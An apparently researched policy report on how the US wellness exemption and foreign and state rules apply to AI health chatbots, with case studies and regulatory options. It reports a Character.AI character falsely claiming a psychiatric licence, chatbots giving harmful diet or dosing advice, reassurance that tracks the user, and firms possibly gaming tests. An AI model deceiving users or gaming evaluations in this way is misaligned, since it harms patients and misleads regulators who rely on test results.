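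The note made no significant difference to readers' trust in the text or their intention to act on it. For the text on supplements, the average intention to act was 4.51 out of 7 with the note and 4.50 without it. Most readers seem to have missed the note, since only 41.5% of those who were shown it said afterwards that the text had named a source. All three texts were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether a label would protect people from bad advice.

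The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people were more wary, saying they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those experiments compared chatbots with doctors, whereas the German readers judged the text without a comparison. According to the review, this evidence rests largely on what people say they intend to do, which makes the Sichuan trial's hospital records unusually valuable.

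Two smaller studies looked at disclaimers, but neither isolates their effect well. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for those without. The replies also differed in their accuracy and in the seriousness of the problem, so these ranges could hide a moderate effect of the disclaimers.

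Their most useful finding is that participants did not always recognise inaccurate replies, although they trusted them much less than accurate ones, by about 2 points on a 7-point scale. One inaccurate reply concerned a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of something serious. The chatbot attributed it to "eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water, giving lifestyle advice in place of a referral. Thirty-six percent of participants thought this reply was accurate, a higher share than for the wrong replies about chest pain, a rash, heartburn or a child's fever. One example is not enough to show that people find mistaken wellness advice especially plausible, but that would be worth testing.

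In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. The disclaimer's position did not significantly change how much people said it had influenced them. This measure looks unreliable, though, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for those who saw one in bold. People trusted texts on medicine and wellness more than texts on finance or AI, but Todkar grouped medicine and wellness together, so the study can't show whether people trust them differently.

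How a chatbot presents itself can influence people more than small print does. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India received advice from chatbots that presented themselves in different ways. When the chatbot appeared to come from the health department, the workers accepted 90.5% of its correct advice and only 9.1% of its wrong advice. They rejected correct advice most often (25%) when the chatbot presented itself as a friend. The official label seems to have made the workers slow down and check the advice rather than accept it automatically. These were trained workers, so patients at home might react differently.

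*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. If health advice works the same way, users may be more likely to see a doctor when a chatbot explains why their symptom needs one than when it gives a general warning.

All these studies varied the apparent author, the disclaimer or the reasoning. A test of the wellness label would show people the same answer from a product described, for example, as a wellness coach, a medical assistant or an FDA-cleared product, and record whether they booked an appointment. The wellness exemption makes most sense if people rely less on a product marketed only as supporting a healthy lifestyle. If they relied on all three equally, as shoppers did with differently worded fish oil labels, the description would change the seller's legal duties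 without changing the risk to the user.

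## Documented harms, press tests and lawsuits

Researchers who test health advice on people take care not to hurt them. The Oxford trial used invented scenarios, and Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful messages before anyone saw them. Evidence of serious harm therefore comes mostly from doctors, journalists and lawyers, who describe individual cases.

One well-documented case can show that a failure happens, and often how, but not how common it is. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one in ten million of the 230 million people who ask it about health every week, about 1,200 people would be harmed each year. That could lead to many news stories and lawsuits, though the risk to each user would be very small. A single case also can't show that the wellness exemption caused the failure, because nobody knows what the model would have written under a different law.

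The cases that become public are also unusual, because doctors write up rare poisonings and journalists look for shocking answers. Like hospital records of supplement injuries, published cases probably miss most of the slow harm from going without an effective medicine. Answer drift would be most likely to cause this kind of harm.

### A substitute for table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury. A 60-year-old man who was worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online. He then came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him.

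BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* describes a man who had paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. He had bromism, a syndrome caused by too much bromide, which was once a common sedative. BOOM notes that doctors once linked bromism to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions.

His doctors never saw the conversation, but they put a similar question to an early version of ChatGPT, asking what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide is a sensible replacement for chloride in some cleaning products, so the model may have treated the man's question about food as one about chemistry. Without the transcript, nobody can tell whether he made clear that he planned to eat it.

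Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a question that falls on the wellness side of FDA's line, since it is about diet and mentions no disease. When Live Science asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man had not asked for a diagnosis or treatment, so that disclaimer would not have warned him off. Another term, against treating the output as a sole source of information, fits his case better.

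A model trained to be careful about drugs and diseases might not apply that care here, as a critic of the exemption could argue, but a model without such training could make the same mistake. A rule based on likely harm would have had a better chance of preventing it, because replacing an everyday food ingredient with an industrial chemical is dangerous whatever the purpose.

### Tessa and weight loss

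Tessa, a chatbot promoted by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), most closely illustrates the problem with a boundary based on claims. Michigan Public (2023) reports that researchers originally designed it to help prevent eating disorders. NEDA presented Tessa as "a meaningful prevention resource" as it was closing its long-running national helpline.

Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot Tessa. According to the Daily Dot, Tessa gave her healthy eating tips, suggested losing one to two pounds a week, and said that "eating disorder recovery & intentional weight loss can coexist and be done safely". *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* adds that Tessa suggested counting calories. Other users posted screenshots in which, according to Patient Safety Learning's *USA*, Tessa kept recommending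 dieting and calorie restriction after the user disclosed an eating disorder.

NEDA took its chatbot, Tessa, offline, saying that it was investigating and that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful". Fortune (2023) notes that this came less than a week after NEDA announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa. NEDA disputed that description, calling the helpline and Tessa "not comparable".

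The FDA's wellness guidance classifies helping people with weight-loss goals as a general wellness claim and treating an eating disorder as a medical one. Tessa's declared purpose, preventing eating disorders, was closer to the medical side, because the legal definition of a device includes products intended to prevent disease. But its advice to lose one or two pounds a week belonged on the wellness side. Although that advice is standard for people who want to lose weight and would be unremarkable on most diet apps, it can worsen anorexia.

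A rule based on a claim's wording can't separate those two readers, because the wording is identical. FDA's test for low risk doesn't help much either, since it focuses on how a product acts on the body. NEDA knew something about its users that the makers of ordinary diet apps often don't, because most people who opened Tessa were presumably worried about their eating. If a disease claim had required NEDA to prove that Tessa was safe for those people, testing might have caught the problem, though a review of the original version might have found nothing wrong.

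Tessa's dangerous advice was apparently a later addition. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped design Tessa, told KSHB that it was programmed only to run a body positivity course and give replies written by psychologists and psychiatrists. Two small studies had found that it reduced people's concerns about their weight. After reading Maxwell's exchanges with Tessa, Fitzsimmons-Craft concluded that it was giving AI-generated replies, including diet advice that was not in the original program. Michigan Public also attributes the weight-loss advice to AI features added later.

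Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone added the features to satisfy the FDA or to avoid it. A text generator trained on the vast amount of dieting advice online would behave this way without any regulatory pressure. The Tessa case is therefore good evidence that wellness advice can be dangerous, but it does little to show that the exemption produces more of it.

In the bromide case, the injury is certain but the conversation is missing. Tessa's designer could read what the chatbot wrote, but Maxwell was testing it, so her exchange documents the advice and not an injury.

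### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, reach a wider audience than Tessa, which people used when looking for help with eating. For an investigation published in January 2026, the Guardian showed some of these summaries to health charities and medical experts.

One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the newspaper that this was the opposite of the right advice, because many of these patients struggle to keep weight on and need the calories to be strong enough for treatment. As with Tessa, the advice sounds like ordinary healthy eating and would be reasonable for many people. But the search named the disease, so the summary should have reflected it.

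Another error was plainly on the medical side. A summary about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without enough context, such as the patient's age and sex. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared their results with those numbers, decided they were healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment. FDA raised the same danger of false reassurance in its warning letter to WHOOP.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to well-known sources and recommended expert advice. It later removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests. The removal suggests that Google accepted there was a problem with those answers, but it does not show how many other searches produced similar ones. The errors fell on both sides of FDA's line, in cancer diets and in test results. That pattern fits a system that summarises web pages badly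 better than one that steers users towards wellness advice, since such steering would not involve interpreting liver tests.

### Chatbots run by the government

Government chatbots are a useful comparison because a government giving free advice has no sales to protect and little reason to word its claims to avoid the device rules. The White House launched one, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The same day, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

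For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) gives an example of a good answer from the first day of America.gov, the chatbot President Donald Trump launched. At an event with Kennedy, a longtime critic of the medical consensus on vaccines, Trump had claimed that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. The chatbot answered that the country did not require 72 shots and that CDC provides guidance for clinicians. It added that CDC materials had described protecting children from 14 diseases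 before the age of two, and that "combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases covered".

Most of these questions concern infectious disease and autism, which are well outside the wellness category, so a company's wish to keep its wellness status can't explain mistakes in the answers. The model may misread a source, or the source may be wrong. In November 2025, for instance, the CDC rewrote its page on autism to cast doubt on the finding that vaccines do not cause it. A chatbot that relies only on official sources will tend to repeat their errors.

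America.gov also shows how quickly a press test can go out of date. Legum found that it answered a question about grocery prices on the morning of the launch, refused in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered a question about voter fraud in the 2020 election on the first day, but replied on the next that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. These questions were not about health, but answers on medicines could change just as fast. Testing for an effect of new FDA rules would require repeating the same questions over days or weeks, because a single test might record a temporary change.

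Kennedy's department runs a second chatbot on realfood.gov, a website that offers help with planning meals and replacing processed food. If a private company sold the same service, the FDA would probably not consider it a device. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reports that the chatbot recommended foods for that purpose and answered a question about the most nutrient-dense part of the human body to eat.

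Few people will ask those questions in earnest, so the test is weak evidence about the chatbot's everyday advice. But it suggests that the guardrails were weak on a wellness subject, even though the department that oversees FDA ran the chatbot. Developers may simply think nutrition is a safe topic. Equally weak guardrails in a commercial wellness app would therefore be poor evidence that its maker had studied the exemption.

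### A psychiatrist on Character.AI

The lawsuits so far consist mainly of allegations, but courts can compel companies to hand over internal documents, which might eventually provide the direct evidence of motive that is missing for ChatGPT Health.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania and its medical licensing board sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a site where people create and talk to AI characters. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) summarises the complaint. A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a character called Emilie, which had about 45,000 interactions with users. When the investigator described feeling sad and tired, Emilie suggested depression. It then claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a British licence to practise psychiatry, and gave a false licence number.

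The state alleges this was the unlicensed practice of medicine and is seeking an order to stop it. Character Technologies replied that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. It also said it tells users, in prominent disclaimers in every chat, to treat everything a character says as fiction.

If the allegations are true, Emilie was giving medical rather than wellness advice, since it raised a possible diagnosis while posing as a psychiatrist. The company's defence doesn't rely on calling the chatbot a wellness product either. A seller who describes a chatbot as entertainment makes no health claim, so product drift can extend beyond the wellness category. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer, told Payne that the case raises the question of how far a developer must police what users do with its product.

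Another lawyer, Rachel Sher, expects the court to consider whether the chatbot's purpose was to give medical advice or more general guidance. But the wellness exemption could not settle the case by itself, because it concerns federal device rules and Pennsylvania is suing under its own medical practice law. Chris Robertson, a law professor, says a product can break such a law and still be a device. He thinks FDA is letting chatbot companies escape rules that Congress meant to apply to them. FDA declined to tell Payne whether AI doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation.

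### The cases against OpenAI

Three lawsuits against OpenAI concern advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave individual patients. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed the first in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* quotes one line as "God did not design your body to endlessly fail."

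Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of putting profit and user engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis, lawsuit alleges*, published on October 16, 2026, reports that Rosenthal went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor.

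In the third case, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court in October 2026 over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

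These accounts date from around the time of filing, before any court had tested the claims. A complaint presents one side, and lawyers choose which messages to quote from conversations that may have run for months, so the complaints may omit any warnings ChatGPT gave. Even complete transcripts would not show what caused the injuries. Rosenthal's mental health might have worsened without ChatGPT, and a person with epilepsy can have a fatal seizure while taking medicine as prescribed.

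If the allegations are accurate, two of the three cases are the reverse of answer drift. Rosenthal and the parents describe a model that gave directive advice about prescription drugs, where FDA's rules and the fear of lawsuits should have led to the most caution. The 2026 mental health audit found that models rarely gave patients a dose, but it tested only single questions. A guardrail that holds for the first reply may fail in a long conversation with a determined user.

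The Winters case is closer to the harmful form of drift, because ChatGPT allegedly reassured the man when he needed urgent care. But reassurance about serious symptoms is not wellness advice in FDA's sense. ChatGPT might have offered it because models tend to agree with their users, and its religious tone suggests it was adapting to a pastor.

Lawsuits would probably centre on drug advice even if bad wellness advice did more harm overall. Plaintiffs have to show that the advice caused the harm, which is easier when someone stops an anti-seizure drug and dies than when the harm takes years to appear. Claims of unlicensed practice also fit drug advice better, because nobody needs a licence to recommend magnesium. Lawyers therefore have good reasons to turn down clients harmed by supplement or diet tips.

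In the seller's-choice model, these suits raise D, the damages and legal costs a company expects, mainly for advice about medicines and symptoms. OpenAI could respond by making ChatGPT more cautious about doses while leaving its diet advice alone, which would produce answer drift without any change in FDA's policy. Researchers comparing answers from before and after January 2026 will have to account for the lawsuits filed in July and October.

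## Other ways to draw the boundary

Courts deal with harm after it happens, but a regulator that wants to prevent harm has to decide which products to check beforehand. A seller's claims are only one possible basis for that decision. The alternatives are easier to compare using one example, in which a person with type 2 diabetes asks a wellness chatbot whether berberine can replace metformin.

Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, and in the United States it needs a prescription. Berberine, a plant compound that Americans can buy as a supplement, also seems to lower blood sugar. In a trial that Yin, Xing and Ye published in Metabolism in 2008, it worked about as well as metformin over three months, but that comparison involved only 36 people. No large trial has shown that berberine prevents the heart attacks and kidney damage that diabetes can cause. It can also interfere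 with how the body breaks down other medicines.

A good answer would tell the person not to stop metformin without speaking to whoever prescribed it, and explain why. It would also ask what prompted the question, since metformin often upsets the stomach and a slow-release tablet may solve that. A dangerous answer would give a dose of berberine and tell the person to switch. A vague answer would say berberine "supports healthy blood sugar" and suggest talking to a doctor.

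The current American test depends mostly on the maker's claims, so all three answers could come from an exempt product. The vague one fits the exemption best because it names neither a disease nor a drug. Similar products already exist. In December 2024, Dexcom added AI-written tips to the app for Stelo, its over-the-counter glucose sensor. The tips relate users' readings to their meals, sleep and activity.

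### Judging what the software does

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026, offers a different starting point. It is neither law nor guidance. It proposes no policy change and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

FDA would place each function of a product on two scales, according to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render. The first scale runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting with less and less human supervision. The second measures how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relies on it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives the agency's examples.

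| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs a person | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The berberine question and the insulin example both concern a change in diabetes treatment, but a wrong insulin dose can kill within hours, while stopping metformin usually causes harm over months or years. If FDA counted only immediate harm, advice to switch to berberine would score only a little higher than advice on poison ivy. Most of the harm that worries critics of the wellness exemption is slow, so the grid would leave it out unless FDA counted harm over a long enough period.

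FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so advice that is more specific, personal or focused on action would count as more directive even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. The agency also asks how to treat conversations that gradually turn into instructions. A user might begin by asking what berberine is, then ask how much people take, and only then mention metformin. Together the answers amount to a treatment plan, even though each might look harmless alone.

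This describes a chatbot better than the seller's marketing does. However, FDA would apply it only to functions that are already medical devices, so a wellness chatbot outside the device definition would not be assessed on the grid. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not explain which generative AI functions are devices.

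Congress could rewrite the exclusion for wellness software to use the grid as the boundary. More narrowly, FDA could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a function that answers questions about replacing metformin, because that function is related to treating a disease. The statute gives that argument some support. Neither change seems likely soon. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, and notes that FDA's earlier discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, several years before its key guidance documents.

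If FDA drew the line this way, companies would have a new reason to make their answers vague. "Keep taking your metformin until you have spoken to your doctor" is the safest advice for this user, and it is plainly directive. "Some people with diabetes take berberine, and research is continuing" is less directive and much less useful. A developer who wanted a low score would train the model to give answers like the second. FDA's attention to substance would not prevent this drift, because the answers really would be less specific.

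In its comments to FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales in principle but warned of a related problem, that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products with the lines in mind instead of the risk. This is the notch problem from the research on bunching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FDA scored directiveness from 0 to 10 and required $4 million of testing for every product above 5. A company could save $4 million by lowering a product's score from 5.1 to 4.9. If the required testing instead rose by $400,000 per point, the same change would save only $80,000.

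The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually for this reason. It also wants clear, objective criteria with worked examples, so that two companies with similar products get similar treatment. These requests conflict somewhat, because a worked example shows a company exactly what to imitate. Gradual requirements would help more than vague criteria would, since they reduce the reward for getting just below a line while still letting companies know where it is.

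How much access people lose depends mainly on how FDA treats products for patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether these are riskier than products for professionals, because patients may be less able to check an answer. The Chamber opposes presuming that they are. It argues that FDA should consider every step between an answer and a treatment decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the answer. For example, information for a patient to discuss at the next appointment is less risky than advice to change a medicine today.

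That is reasonable for prescription drugs. A chatbot can recommend a statin, but the user still has to persuade a doctor to prescribe it. The user can buy berberine or stop taking metformin without anyone's approval. So by the Chamber's own test, advice to replace a drug with a supplement should rank as riskier than much advice about drugs, yet the wellness exemption treats it as less risky.

### Boundaries in Europe, Britain and Australia

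In the European Union, whether a product counts as a medical device also depends on what its maker intends. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose comes from the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. This definition is narrower than America's in one respect, because it does not mention the maker's knowledge of how customers actually use the product. The regulation's preamble also states that software for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a medical device.

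European rules become stricter once a product has a medical purpose. Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in all three classes before they are sold. A chatbot whose maker advertised help with diabetes treatment would probably need that assessment, but the same chatbot sold for "metabolic wellness" might not.

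In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. A chatbot that gives advice about the supplement berberine would therefore look more like a device if it checked the user's other medicines. This gives developers who want to avoid the device rules a reason to leave out that check, even though it would protect the user.

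Rule 11 also makes it expensive to sell software as medical rather than wellness, because little medical software qualifies for class I, where makers can mostly certify themselves. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added to the cost by treating AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the device regulation, including Rule 11. Lower requirements would improve access to medical software and give makers less reason to call it wellness.

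Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health tools in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose and how much the software does. A digital leaflet on low mood is unlikely to be a device, but software that analyses a person's answers and produces individual advice may be one if it has a medical purpose. The guidance doesn't cover diabetes, but the same reasoning would separate a web page about berberine from a chatbot that discusses the user's own prescription. In its general guidance, the MHRA also rejects the disclaimer "this product is not a medical device" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

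Australia comes closest to a boundary based on risk. Since 2021 its Therapeutic Goods Administration has excluded several kinds of consumer health software from regulation. One exclusion covers software for managing an existing condition, but only if the condition is not serious and the software suggests no specific treatment. A product meant to advise people with type 2 diabetes on berberine would meet neither requirement.

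| Place | What matters besides the maker's stated purpose | How the berberine chatbot might stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Seriousness of a wrong decision, but only once the purpose is medical | Sell it for well-being and omit interaction checks |
| Britain (mental health tools) | How much the software itself does | Offer general reading instead of individual advice |
| Australia | Seriousness of the condition and whether the software suggests treatment | Describe it as a general wellness tool that does not address diabetes |

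The TGA's exclusions predate ChatGPT. After a public consultation in 2024, the agency concluded it should review some of them, including the one for digital mental health tools, because AI had changed what such software could do. Australia's conditions could be a useful model for the United States, because makers would no longer gain by replacing "treats diabetes" with "supports people with diabetes". The conditions would still depend at the outset on the maker's stated purpose, so a general-purpose assistant whose marketing never mentions diabetes would still be hard to classify.

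### Licensing AI by tested competence

Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and then answer a wide range of questions on their own judgement, without submitting each piece of advice for approval. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar licensing framework for AI in JAMA in 2026, and Innolitics lists their proposal among the sources for FDA's discussion paper. FDA's version would work within device law, and the agency would still authorise a product rather than license a practitioner.

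Under FDA's approach, a company would first test its finished product, including its instructions and guardrails, not only the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten areas of testing, several of which apply directly to the berberine question.

| Area of testing | What a berberine test might check |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | The chatbot doesn't reassure a user with very high blood sugar who has already stopped metformin |
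| Handling uncertainty | It doesn't present small trials as settled evidence |
| Clinical knowledge | It knows that berberine can interact with other medicines |
| Gathering information | It asks why the user wants to stop metformin |
| Reliability | It gives the same advice when the user rewords the question |

The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real use. It might test the product on past patients' questions, have it generate hidden answers during normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

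The second stage matters because models that do well when tested on their own can do worse when members of the public use them, as the Oxford trial showed. A model could pass a written exam on berberine's drug interactions and still give bad advice to someone who never mentions taking other medicines.

Licensing would appeal to anyone worried about answer drift, because a company that paid for the required proof and passed could let its model give plainer, better answers. A licensed chatbot could discuss metformin, berberine and slow-release tablets in the same answer, since its legal position would no longer depend on avoiding the subject of treatment.

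But a licensing law would also have to define which products need a licence. If it covered any product that does a clinician's work, a wellness company would reply that its product doesn't. If it covered any product that answers questions about prescription drugs, the easiest way to avoid needing a licence would be to refuse all questions about metformin and go on discussing berberine, which would be deliberate answer drift. A sensible definition would therefore have to cover advice about managing a disease, whatever the proposed remedy.

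Companies could also train their models to pass the test. FDA acknowledges that public test questions can end up in a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly would reduce these problems. FDA is considering whether qualified independent organisations could maintain test sets and run parts of the assessment, so that companies would not have to write their own tests.

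The Chamber dislikes general "competency" and wants FDA to test specific tasks, so that a pass doesn't suggest humanlike ability. FDA already plans to choose tests according to a product's purpose and risk, which answers part of this objection. The objection is harder to answer for a chatbot that people can ask anything, because nobody can list all its tasks in advance. In the comment *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, suggests that much of the proposal is ordinary testing under a new name, and that FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what its product must do.

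Another dispute is over who may license medical work. Traditionally, states license doctors and the FDA authorises products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Testing on this scale would favour large companies. To address this, FDA proposes a confidential file in which the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) could describe the model's training data, known failures and safeguards. A start-up could then cite the file in its own application, with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The scheme would be voluntary, and FDA concedes that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

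FDA can already clear narrow medical products under the existing system. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed medical protocol, supervised by a clinician. The two sources may disagree about whether that counts as generative AI doing the regulated work. A product built this way could not give an open-ended answer about berberine unless someone had written that answer into the protocol.

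### Restricting titles and services

Some states regulate how an AI system may be presented or what service it may provide. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers and deployers from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that advice from an AI system comes from a licensed human professional. The ban covers both advertising and the system's output, and each use is a separate violation. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it.

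In the berberine example, a chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Patel, endocrinologist" would break this law, but one called "Glucose Buddy" could give the same dangerous answer and comply, because the law does not address the quality of the advice. The law is easy to defend as a rule against deception because compliance costs almost nothing and no user loses access to advice. It would have been relevant to Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist on Character.AI, if the character had been talking to a Californian.

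Illinois went further in August 2025, when it banned anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but the AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law covers only mental health, but a similar law for diabetes care might forbid any unlicensed service from recommending a change of treatment. The wellness chatbot would then have to refuse the berberine question or send the user to a professional.

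A claim-based boundary can easily return, as it does in Illinois's law, which exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". A company can reduce its legal risk by changing how it describes its product. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Earkick, a mental health chatbot, had recently replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care" on its website. Earkick had earlier adopted therapy terms partly so that people would find it in searches. The new wording is among the clearest examples of product drift involving an AI chatbot, and it came when states, not FDA, were tightening their rules.

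The loss of access can also be large. Slingshot AI stopped offering its chatbot, Ash, in Illinois, according to the same report, and urged users there to write to their legislators. Some of those users may have turned to a therapist, but others probably turned to ChatGPT, which is not presented as therapy and was still available. If so, the law moved people from a specialised product to a general one without reducing the amount of mental health advice they got from AI.

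### Keeping the exemption and adding checks

Congress could also leave wellness products exempt from review but require their makers to keep evidence for their claims, report serious incidents and accept random testing. Any company selling health advice would have these duties, whether or not it mentioned a disease. The berberine chatbot could go on sale immediately, but its maker would have to provide, on request, the evidence for the chatbot's statements about blood sugar.

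American supplement law contains weaker versions of two of these duties. A 2006 law requires sellers to report serious adverse events to FDA. Sellers must also have evidence for their claims, though FDA cannot compel them to hand it over. A version for AI would need to give the regulator that power, or require companies to file the evidence before launch.

Incident reports would pick up a sudden injury such as the bromide poisoning, but they would probably miss a person whose kidneys fail years after stopping metformin. The chatbot's maker could do better by searching its records for users who say they have stopped a prescribed drug, but that would mean inspecting very private conversations.

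Random testing works better for slow harm, because testers can look for bad advice without waiting for an injury. If a chatbot gives the dangerous berberine answer in 1% of conversations, 300 independent tests have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If it gives that answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, about 30,000 tests are needed for the same chance. The 2026 mental health audit collected more than 35,000 answers, so testing on that scale is feasible. Testers would need to use ordinary accounts, because a company that recognised them could give them a more careful version of the chatbot.

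For products that are already devices, FDA's discussion paper describes similar checks after release. A company might repeat its original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or monitor for a gradual decline in performance. Repeated tests matter because the supplier of the underlying model may update it without the chatbot maker's involvement, so a product that gave a good answer about berberine in March could give a bad one in June.

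FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would profit from more demand for monitoring, argues strongly for this. It says a study before launch tests only one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. The objection is that early users would be exposed to risks that the study would have found. With berberine, those users could be harmed long before monitoring revealed the problem.

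Lenz doubts FDA would follow through, because the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, argued in comments on AI devices generally that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring rules could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reports. The group prefers to rely on existing quality systems, adjusted to each product's risk.

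That answer works less well for wellness products, because FDA does not enforce the quality rules against them and many are not devices. FDA could partly address this without Congress. Where it has chosen not to enforce device requirements, it could begin enforcing only the injury-reporting requirement. It could not do this for software that the statute excludes, so a company might delete its remaining disease claims to qualify for the exclusion.

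### Objections and replies

FDA's consultation closed on October 19, 2026. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

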